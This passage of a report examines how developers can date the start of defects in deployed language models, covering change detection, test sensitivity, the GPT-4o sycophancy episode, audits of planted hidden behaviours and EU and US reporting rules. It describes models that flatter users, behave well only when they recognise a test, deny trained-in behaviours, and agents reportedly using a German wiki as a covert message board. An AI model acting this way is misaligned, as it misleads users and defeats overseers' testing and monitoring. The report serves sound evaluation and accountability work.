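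Only 23% of the endpoints that the group could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the words a model returns. The method searches for prompts on which two next words are almost exactly tied, because a tiny change in the model will break the tie. With five such prompts and three answers to each, it scored 0.9 on altered models, and 0.87 after one step of extra training. Over 23 days it flagged 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One of the eight matched a provider's changelog entry, which recorded that requests for an older Mistral model now went to an entirely different one.

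Hourly or daily checks can date a change to within a day or so, compared with two months in the ChatGPT study. But they can't distinguish new weights from new infrastructure or show whether a change did any harm. The customer gets a short list of dates and still has to connect the defect to one of them.

Tests also differ in what they count as a change. *AgentProv* (2026) checks a provider by how its model chooses tools. It accepted seven of nine endpoints as the advertised model, while model equality testing accepted one and another test accepted two. The results probably differ because some providers add hidden system prompts, which change the wording of answers but not the choice of tools. Seven may be the better answer if the question is whether the weights are genuine. But a hidden prompt could cause a model to give an unsafe dose, so the stricter tests are more useful for dating when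 that began.

A fault that affects only some requests is harder to find. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested a way to detect when a middleman secretly swaps in another model for some or all of a conversation. After eight turns, the test caught every full substitution, about 78% of cases in which half the turns came from the other model, and about 35% when a quarter did. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 11% of sessions with no substitution. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. If the misrouted requests had been spread at random, eight turns would have had only a 6% chance of including at least one.

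### Agents that change as people use them

An agent with a memory can change without any action by the developer. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe such an agent at each step by its weights, its memory, its tools and skills, and its workflow rules. After a task, the agent may propose and store an update to any of these. The weights can change if the agent loads an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for some purpose. Chen and colleagues argue that safety has to be checked both when the agent stores an update and when it later uses it.

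Suppose an agent reads the adult dose of a medicine on a web page in July and saves it as a note. In August it turns the note into a standing rule for all questions about that medicine. In September a parent asks about a child and receives the adult dose. The note was accurate when the agent saved it. Chen and colleagues stress that harmless material can become unsafe when an agent reuses it too broadly.

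July, August and September are all possible start dates. The survey distinguishes permission to store an item from the item's authority to influence later actions, which favours August. Before then, the agent would probably have treated the note as one fact among many. From August onwards, any question about a child would have produced the adult dose, even if nobody asked one until September. If the developer has kept dated copies of the agent's memory and rules, it can check this by putting the parent's question to each copy. Without those copies, it may have to date the defect from the agent's first use of the medicine page.

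Deleting the July note would not close the window, because the rule that the agent made from it would remain.

### New users and new uses

The failure rates in the table rose although neither the model nor the serving system changed. Perhaps a pharmacy chain added the service to its app on 1 September, and worried parents began asking a question that office workers had rarely asked. The natural start date would then be 1 September, when the new use began.

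A developer might object that it never tested the model for parents and cannot be responsible for every use people find. This is a fair point about blame, particularly if the developer had warned against medical use. But it is a weaker reason for leaving out the earlier months, because the model would have failed the same question in July, and the table shows that a few people asked it then. If the developer restates the conditions as "questions from parents about doses", the failure rate was 30% from the first day of version C.

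Which description to use depends on the task. To decide which versions to re-test, the developer should use the parents' questions as a fixed set, because an old version that still has customers will fail on those questions too. To estimate harm, the developer needs the number of people who asked such questions each day.

An average rate can also hide a defect when a service grows. Suppose the invented service doubles to two million conversations a day by attracting programmers, who never ask about medicines. The rate of unsafe doses falls from 10 per million to 5. Under a threshold of 6 per million, the defect would count as ended, although ten people a day would still receive an unsafe dose. A developer should therefore apply its threshold to the rate among people who ask the relevant kind of question, or use a daily count alongside the overall rate.

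### New knowledge about old behaviour

Sometimes nothing changes except what people know about the model. Suppose that on 15 September a researcher publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety training, and that it works on Version C nine times in ten.

The case for dating this weakness from C's release in July is that the attack would have worked on any day since then. A lock that opens with a paperclip is defective even before anyone shows how to open it. Criminals who find an attack have good reason to keep it secret, so they may use it long before it is published. Dating defects from publication would also reward developers for not searching for attacks, since defects found later would be counted as newer.

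The case for dating the defect from the jailbreak's publication is that researchers keep finding new attacks, and probably every released model is open to some that nobody has thought of. If all of these counted from release, every model would be defective from its first day, and the start date would no longer help anyone decide what to check or whom to warn. The measured failure rate also supports the later date, because until somebody sends the jailbreak, it makes up none of the real requests and causes no harm.

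Many companies don't treat a jailbreak as a defect. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security weaknesses. Jailbreaks were in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document take control of a model. A company that leaves jailbreaks out of scope might never assign one a start date.

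The argument for dating the defect to release is stronger for deciding which versions to repair, because every version with the weakness is now open to attack by anyone who has read the publication. For finding victims, the right date depends on the logs, which the developer can search from July onwards now that it knows what the attack looks like. If somebody used the attack on 3 August, the harm began by then. If complete logs show no use before 15 September, that is a reasonable date for the start of exposure, even though the weakness is older.

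A stricter standard raises a similar problem. Suppose a medicines regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug on 1 September, and C keeps stating the old maximum. In July that answer matched the best available guidance, and no careful developer would have wanted a different one. If later standards could make earlier answers defective, any answer might eventually become defective, and developers would have a reason to oppose tighter standards. On the other hand, the old dose had the same effect on a patient's liver in July as in September.

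How far back to date the defect depends largely on why the standard changed. If the regulator acted on new evidence of liver damage, people who followed the old advice in July may need a blood test, and the developer should warn them even though it had done nothing wrong at the time. If the developer only decided that its model should no longer discuss doses, the defect need not be dated earlier than the new policy, because someone who was told a correct dose in July doesn't need a warning.

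## What a passed test shows about a learned model

The t and t/2 rules both count from the last passed test and assume the test would have failed if the defect had been present. This is usually reasonable for a standby pump, because testing the pump means making it do its job. A safety test of a language model consists of a few hundred questions, while the model answers a million a day, so a model with a rare defect can easily pass. Whether a developer can rely on a pass in August and not check July depends on how likely the test was to miss the defect.

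### The chance that a defective model passes

The formula for re-testing old versions also applies to a safety test. If a defective model gives an unsafe answer to each of n prompts with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The test's sensitivity, the probability that it fails when the defect is present, is therefore

s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The monthly test in the invented example has 200 prompts. If they resemble users' ordinary questions, p is 1 in 100,000. If the developer instead wrote 200 questions about doses of medicines, p might be 1%. (It would not be 30%, because in August nobody knew the wording that produces an unsafe dose three times in ten.)

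| Test | Unsafe answers per prompt | Chance that the defective model passes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary prompts | 0.001% | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| 200 targeted prompts | 1% | 0.134 | 86.6% |
| 300 targeted prompts | 1% | 0.049 | 95.1% |
| 300,000 ordinary prompts | 0.001% | 0.050 | 95.0% |

If a model answers all 200 prompts safely, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n, or 1.5%. A service that failed at that rate on ordinary questions would give 15,000 unsafe answers a day. The August pass therefore rules out failure on that scale, but it gives the developer almost no information about a defect that affects ten people a day.

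These figures assume that the grader recognises every unsafe answer. In the experiments on harmful medical advice described earlier, Kaplan used a language model as the grader and checked it on answers already known to be good or bad. The grader accepted all the good answers but caught only 77% of the bad ones. At that detection rate, the defective model's chance of passing the targeted test rises from 0.134 to 0.213.

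The limit of 3/n also applies only to the settings used in the test. The grader found no harmful answers to 240 new medical questions from Kaplan's model trained on half harmful advice when the model reasoned first. By the 3/n limit, that would put the failure rate below about 1.25%. With reasoning off, the rate was 25%.

Real tests often tolerate a few bad replies and compare the total with an earlier version's. That comparison takes far more prompts. Distinguishing the rates in Kaplan's example, 0.4% and 0.9%, takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and a study of that size would still miss the difference one time in five. A test of 200 prompts would produce about one bad reply at the lower rate and about two at the higher.

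### How far a pass should move the date

Suppose the developer has found the defect in version C and doesn't yet know whether it is in the weights or came from a change to a search tool in mid-August. The developer considers the two equally likely, so the probability that the defect was already present on 1 August is 0.5. It then uses Bayes' rule to update this probability on the passed test.

With the ordinary test, the probability that the defect was present and the model passed anyway is 0.5 × 0.998 = 0.499. The probability that the defect was absent and the model passed is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, assuming that a sound model always passes. The model did pass, so one of these two things happened, and the probability that it was the first is

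0.499 / (0.499 + 0.5) ≈ 0.50.

The pass has changed nothing. With the targeted test, the first product is 0.5 × 0.134 = 0.067, and the probability falls to

0.067 / (0.067 + 0.5) ≈ 0.12.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, where a pass simply multiplies the odds that the defect was present by 1 − s.

The starting odds matter as much as the test. A developer with good reason to blame the weights might start with a 90% probability that the defect was present, or odds of nine to one. A pass on the targeted test lowers the odds to 9 × 0.134 ≈ 1.2 to one, so the defect was still more likely present than not. If engineers establish that the defect is in weights that have not changed since 1 July, the probability is 1 and a pass cannot lower it.

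If the defect was present on 1 August, it probably dates from C's release a month earlier, and about 310 people received an unsafe answer in July. A developer that starts its window on 1 August will therefore miss about 155 people on average if it relies on the ordinary test and about 37 if it relies on the targeted one.

A developer may date the defect to after a passed test if the pass leaves only a small chance that the defect was already there. How small depends on the harm the defect could cause. If the developer accepts a 5% chance, and the chance before the test was 50%, the test needs a sensitivity of about 95%, which takes 293 targeted prompts or 294,000 ordinary ones. If the chance before the test was 90%, it takes 512 targeted prompts.

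A test that is useless for detecting one defect can be good enough for another. Suppose an engineer had accidentally switched off a filter in July, and the model had then answered 5% of ordinary prompts unsafely. Its chance of passing all 200 would have been less than 1 in 25,000, so the August pass is enough to date any such defect to after the test.

Successful use also counts as a pass and is sometimes the better test. Suppose that C had the defect from its release and that each unsafe answer had the 1 in 500 chance assumed earlier of leading the developer to the defect. The probability that all 310 unsafe answers in July went unnoticed would then be 0.54. A month without a warning would therefore lower the probability that C had the defect from 0.5 to 0.35, a larger drop than the test of 200 ordinary prompts produces. But the 1 in 500 chance is a guess and may be far too high.

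### Passing the same test again

Repeated passes on a test are not independent evidence when the prompts stay the same. Six monthly passes on the targeted test would be almost conclusive if they were independent. Rerunning the same prompts allows for the randomness in the model's answers, but if none of them has the wording that triggers the defect, a defective model can pass for years.

Let c be the probability that a test is blind to the defect in this way. A defective model then passes k runs of the same n prompts with probability

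c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^(nk).

If c is 0.5 and the test otherwise works like the targeted one, a model with the defect passes one run with probability 0.567 and all three runs with probability 0.501. If the probability of the defect was 0.5 before testing, the first pass lowers it to 0.36, and the next two lower it only to 0.33. A developer that wrongly treated the three passes as independent would calculate 0.15.

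If a developer starts at even odds that a model has a defect, and c is the probability that the test cannot reveal that defect, then repeated passes cannot lower the probability of a defect below c/(1 + c). When c is one half, that limit is one third. To reach 5%, the developer needs to be about 95% sure that the test could reveal the defect.

New prompts help if they are really different. Kaplan asked most questions in six different wordings and found that answers to the same question tended to agree. This agreement multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so as a rough guide, 200 prompts made by rewording a smaller set may provide only as much evidence as 67 independent prompts. A defective model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 67 about half the time. Kaplan makes the same criticism of a well-known evaluation of misaligned models, which has only eight questions and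 therefore provides eight independent pieces of evidence, however many replies the researchers collect.

A pass on an overall score is even weaker evidence. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of misbehaviour in a model trained on harmful advice. The average did not change, although two of the seven clearly did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a defective model passing its tests is a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company tested the update and released it to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a possible safety problem because people ask ChatGPT for advice on personal matters.

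Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts), including those for behaviour. The company had also given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the user trial had gone well.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. So c, as defined above, was close to 1, and more prompts of the same kind would not have helped reveal the problem.

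The user trial had a worse problem because it measured approval, through ratings and a choice between two answers, and flattery tends to win approval. Training had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to cause the flattery. So the trial partly measured what had gone wrong. If a flattering version would please the trial users nine times in ten, and a sound version six times in ten, a good result raises the probability of a defect from 0.5 to 0.6. A developer who treated that trial as a last passed test would have wrongly become more confident that the model was sound.

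Ordinary use revealed the model's flattery within two days of the full release. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, far more than any trial has. On the night of Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI dated the sycophancy defect to one version of GPT-4o, counting from the start of that version's rollout, which gives a window of about five days. Earlier versions may also have had it. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year and had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had no evaluation for sycophancy, so the fact that earlier versions passed its tests is not evidence either way. OpenAI later said it was adding such evaluations to its release process. Running them on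 the older versions too could have shown whether those versions had the defect.

### Estimating failures too rare for a test

Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A prompt that gets a safe answer today may get an unsafe one on the thousandth attempt, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's probability of getting an unsafe answer. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

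The researchers convert P, the probability of a bad answer to a prompt, to a score, ψ = −log(−log P). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above a given ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises, and the forecast extends that line.

For example, suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts fail at least 0.1% of the time (10^−3) and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1% of the time (10^−2). The exponent shrinks by a third, from −3 to −2, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 should then fail at least 4.6% of the time (10^−1.33), and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least 13% of the time (10^−0.89).

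Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts.

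The developer in the invented example could apply this to the August test by running each of the 200 prompts on C a thousand times. If a few prompts gave an unsafe dose once in 500 attempts, the pass in August was partly luck. If none did, the pass would be somewhat more reassuring, though the forecast assumes that test prompts and users' questions come from the same distribution. The forecast would also go beyond the range in which the method was tested, since one day's traffic is 5,000 times the size of the test and the researchers tried nothing beyond a factor of about 1,000.

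Real conversations can also serve as the test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations from users who allow this, deleting the old model's last answer and having the new model write its own. The company forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a defect affected ten people a day, an error of that size would give an estimate of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

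OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The hypothetical defect, at 1 in 100,000 conversations, is barely common enough to measure. A replay of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a defect that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI therefore continues to use prompts written to provoke bad behaviour.

Outsiders can run a rougher version of this test. When OpenAI used a public collection of conversations instead of its own recent ones, its average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. So a regulator without access to a company's logs could still check a claim that a version was free of a fairly common defect.

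Researchers would like to make a model produce its rare failures on demand. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a generator to do this, and none of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline. The baseline collects ordinary answers until some show the behaviour, then trains a copy of the model on those. If a defect appears once in 100,000 answers, finding each example would take 100,000 answers on average, so a developer would still have to run a large test.

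### Models that recognise a test

All the formulas assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with users, which may not hold if the model can tell the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The probability that a model rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

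A model's internal activity also differs between test prompts and real ones when nobody has asked it to tell them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

Neither result shows that models act on the difference. Li and colleagues measured only what models can do when asked, and Kaplan found no sign that recognition had affected the results of the drift experiments. Models misbehaved about as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

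The effect of recognising a test probably depends on the defect. A model that has learned a wrong dose can't correct it by recognising a test, although it might answer more carefully, but a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being checked could pass every test it recognises. For this second kind of defect, recognition adds to c, the chance that a test is blind. If there is a 20% chance that the model recognises the test and behaves better throughout, no number of passes can lower the probability of a defect from 0.5 to below about 0.17.

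Test recognition also makes versions harder to compare. If version A fails a test and version C passes it, C may be safer, or it may only be better at recognising tests. Newer models tend to recognise tests more reliably, so passing the same test is weaker evidence of safety for a new version than for an old one.

A model is less likely to detect a test that replays real conversations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as a test, but gave that label to almost all traditional evaluations. A developer that wants to use its passed tests as evidence later has good reason to include replayed conversations in its monthly test.

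### Measuring sensitivity with planted defects

People who favour dating from tests have a good reply to most of these objections. A developer can plant a known defect in a copy of its model and see whether the copy fails the test, much as an inspector blows smoke at a smoke alarm to see whether it works. By repeating this many times, the developer can measure the test's sensitivity and use that figure in Bayes' rule.

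In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring one country's interests. They also trained the copies not to admit to the behaviour when asked. Another AI model then investigated each copy and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

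The investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it had only an ordinary chat interface. The best additional tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings of text for the copy to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the copy to hide it. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of copy and 22.2% for the hardest.

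The average conceals large differences between behaviours, and these matter more for dating a particular defect:

| Planted behaviour and method | Found | Even odds after an investigation that finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 behaviours, best tool | 58.0% | 0.30 |
| All 14 behaviours, chat only | 35.5% | 0.39 |
| Withholding information that might harm animals, chat only | 60 of 64 attempts | 0.06 |
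| Agreeing with users who are wrong, chat only | 17 of 64 attempts | 0.42 |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against the third behaviour but weak evidence against the fourth, even though the same method tests for both. A developer that quotes a single sensitivity figure for its whole test suite would be overconfident about some defects and too cautious about others.

The investigator also reliably found planted flattery through chat alone. OpenAI's evaluations had missed the same trait in GPT-4o in 2025, although the planted version may have been more obvious. The investigator's success, and the fact that OpenAI's own testers had sensed something was wrong, suggest that OpenAI missed the flattery mainly because it didn't look for it.

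These detection rates may overstate how often real defects would be found. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges gradually. Allowing ten guesses also made the task easier than a real investigation, where a developer would have to check every guess without knowing which one was right. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

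A developer also needs to know how strong a defect must be for the test to detect it. Kaplan measured this in the experiments with harmful advice, partly by comparing each model with itself to see how large a difference could arise by chance. In comparisons where little or nothing had changed, the smallest shift that the two main sets of questions could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 percentage points. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. Tests of this size can detect a broad change in a model's character, but they are thousands of times too small to detect a defect that appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations.

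Once someone has found a defect, the developer may not need to plant one to measure a test's sensitivity. Version C is known to have the defect on 30 September, so engineers can run the August test on it before they repair it. If C passes all of 20 runs, the test's sensitivity to this defect is probably below 15%, and the August pass can lower a probability of 0.5 that the defect was already present only to about 0.46. If C fails 17 of the 20, the sensitivity is around 85%, and the August pass is substantial evidence that the defect was absent then. The engineers can repeat the same prompts because they are measuring how well that particular set detects the defect.

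This check takes an afternoon, but it requires the exact prompts and grading rules used in August. It also assumes the defect was as common then as it is now. If the unsafe dose was rarer in August, the test was less likely to catch it then, so the measured sensitivity is too high. Planting the defect at several strengths in a copy of a clean version would show how large the overestimate is.

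## Who must be told, and when the deadline starts

Some laws give a developer only a day or two to file a first report, but re-testing old versions and measuring a test's sensitivity can take weeks. Nearly all of these deadlines start when the developer learns of a problem, so moving a defect's start date from August back to January doesn't make a report late. The earlier date does change what the developer must report, and it can add to the people, versions and countries affected.

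### What starts the clock in Europe

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them (text of the Act from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and sets deadlines in days.

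Both duties depend on harm. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident: an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, either developing or using a model can cause a serious incident, so an accident during training may count.

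The specific deadlines for Article 55 reports come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. A developer who signs the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

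Suppose Article 55 covers the model in the invented service. A man takes an unsafe dose on 20 August and is hospitalised, and on 5 October the developer learns that the dose came from its model. The first report is due by 20 October. It must give the incident's start and end dates, "or best approximations thereof", and the incident began on 20 August. The deadline and the incident's date are the same whether the defect goes back to version C in July or version A in January.

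The defect's start date belongs in the account of how the incident came about and in the root cause analysis. The Code leaves the root cause out of the first report. While the incident is unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the developer resolved the man's case on 1 December, the final report would be due by 30 January, four months after the discovery of the defect, which is enough time to restore and re-test versions A and B.

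A longer window can still create new deadlines. If the look-back review finds a woman whom version A harmed in March, that is a second serious incident, and the developer has 15 days from learning of it to report it. The Code allows a developer to add similar incidents to the first report if they occur within that report's reporting period. Under Article 73, a report goes to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, so a longer window may also mean reporting to another country's regulator.

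### When a company knows

If the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of a problem, it matters whose awareness counts. One team at OpenAI saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, about eight weeks before the company connected the attack to its own agents. It is also unclear when OpenAI learned that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company but would not say when. Without either date, outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time.

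The ambiguity in Article 73 is different and concerns when a provider becomes aware of an incident. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires a report as soon as the provider finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a newspaper reports a poisoning on 1 October and the provider connects it to its system on 20 October. If the 15 days run from the newspaper report, they end on 16 October, before the provider has made the connection. The provider could answer that an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it, so it became aware of one on 20 October and has until 4 November. The second reading seems fairer, but it gives a provider that investigates slowly more time to report.

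In practice, Article 73 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives these dates in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* appears to conflict with them, because it postpones only part of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed part contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those rules apply, there are no high-risk systems for Article 73 to cover.

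Even then, many older systems will escape. For a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date, the Act applies only if the provider significantly changes its design afterwards. A hiring tool that nobody has redesigned could have a defect from 2026 that the provider discovers in 2029 without having to report it under Article 73. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.)

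Article 55 is in force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The deadlines compared

Two American states have similar laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two broader European laws can also apply. The Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws in software products, and its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data. The last two rows of the table, included for comparison, come from American rules on vehicle recalls (49 CFR Part 573) and nuclear power plants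 (10 CFR 50.73).

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must it state the period affected? | Look-back limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not in the Article | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Same as Article 55 | Yes, for the incident, with approximate dates allowed | None |
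| AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authority of the country where it occurred | Not in the Article | None in the Article |
| SB 53 | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Date of the incident | None |
| RAISE Act | Learning of the incident | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Date of the incident | None |
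| Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness of an exploited flaw or severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice | National security response team, the EU cybersecurity agency, and affected users | Not expressly | None |
| GDPR | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | Not expressly, but the number of people where possible | None |
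| Vehicle recalls | The maker's determination that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | Federal road safety agency, then owners | Yes, as dates of manufacture | None for the report |
| Nuclear plants | Discovery of the event | 60 days | NRC | Yes, dates and approximate times | 3 years |

None of the AI rules requires the developer to state when a defect began. The Code comes closest, but its start and end dates are those of the incident. A developer could comply by reporting that a man fell ill on 20 August and came home on 23 August, and not give the July release date until the final report.

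None of the AI rules limits how old a reportable event can be, although missing records can limit this in practice. Signatories of the Code must keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but that requirement doesn't cover the ordinary logs where they might find an incident nobody has noticed yet.

The AI rules also contain little about telling users. Under Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, reports go to public authorities. The people who received an unsafe dose may never find out unless the developer chooses to tell them or another law requires it.

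### Defects that nobody has to report

On 30 September, the developer in the invented example knows that its model gives unsafe doses, but it may not know of anyone who has been harmed. In that case, neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires an incident report, since a malfunction that has led to no serious harm isn't a serious incident.

The American laws leave out even more. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed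 to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. A wrong dose would not count under either law, even if it killed someone.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not have covered OpenAI's agent incidents. The wiki activity led to a report in Europe but did not have to lead to one in the United States. (Nolan attributes limits of 15 days and two days to Article 55 itself, but they come from the Code.)

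The Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR can require a report even if no one has been hurt, but only for security problems. The Cyber Resilience Act requires one when an attacker is already exploiting a flaw or a severe security incident has happened, and the GDPR requires one when there has been a breach of personal data. Neither covers a model that states the wrong dose to everyone who asks in a certain way, because no attacker is involved and no data has leaked.

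The Code contains one route for reporting a defect before it causes harm. Developers give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and new evidence that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate. Developers must complete the update within a reasonable time and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

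This duty could apply to a latent defect that makes a model much more useful for building weapons. It is less likely to apply to a defect that causes ten wrong doses a day, because a developer could argue that those errors do not undermine its assessment of systemic risk. The update also goes to the regulator, and the Code requires a public summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

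A deadline that starts when a developer learns of harm also discourages developers from looking for it. The developer in the example may find someone who went to hospital if it searches its logs and contacts users, which would start the 15 days, whereas it may never learn of an incident if it just repairs the model quietly. The Code partly guards against this by requiring developers to track incidents through sources such as media reports, social media and research papers, but it can't easily make them find a harm that nobody has connected with a chatbot.

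### How carmakers identify the vehicles

American carmakers must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that it is related to safety, whether or not it has caused a crash. The report gives the make, model, model year and manufacturing dates of the vehicles that may have the defect, the number of these vehicles, and the estimated percentage that actually have it. The maker must also explain how it decided which vehicles to recall, and how they differ from similar ones it left out.

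The last requirement forces a maker to justify which cars it recalls and which it leaves out. If a welding robot went wrong on 3 May and engineers reset it on 17 May, the maker can show why a car built on 2 May is safe. If it cannot say what was different about earlier cars, it has little reason to exclude them. None of the AI laws above requires a developer to justify its version range this way.

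A recall report for the invented service could read: "Version C was in use from 1 July to 10 October and handled about 101 million conversations. It gave an unsafe dose in about 1 of every 100,000. We excluded versions A and B because each answered the failing question safely in 60 trials." A reader could check each claim, and might object that 60 safe answers show only that the failure rate on that question is probably below 5%.

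The percentage needs more care for a model than for a car. In the welding example, perhaps 2% of the recalled cars have a weak weld, and the rest are sound. Every copy of version C has the same weights, so all of them have the defect, although it appears in very few conversations. An AI report would need to give both the share of deployments with the defect and the share of conversations in which it appears, because either "100% affected" or "0.001% affected" alone would mislead readers.

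Recalls of driving software already work by version. In May 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The recall defined the affected software as all fifth-generation releases from before 7 November 2024, with no starting version. Open-source security records can do the same by listing the first affected version as zero. Waymo could therefore identify the vehicles that needed newer software without finding the release that introduced the fault.

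Waymo had finished updating its fleet months before it filed the recall. It could do this because the five-day filing deadline starts when the maker determines that a safety defect exists, which can be long after the first crash and even after the repair. Because makers can easily postpone that determination, American courts have held that the duty to file also arises when a carmaker should have made it, even if it didn't.

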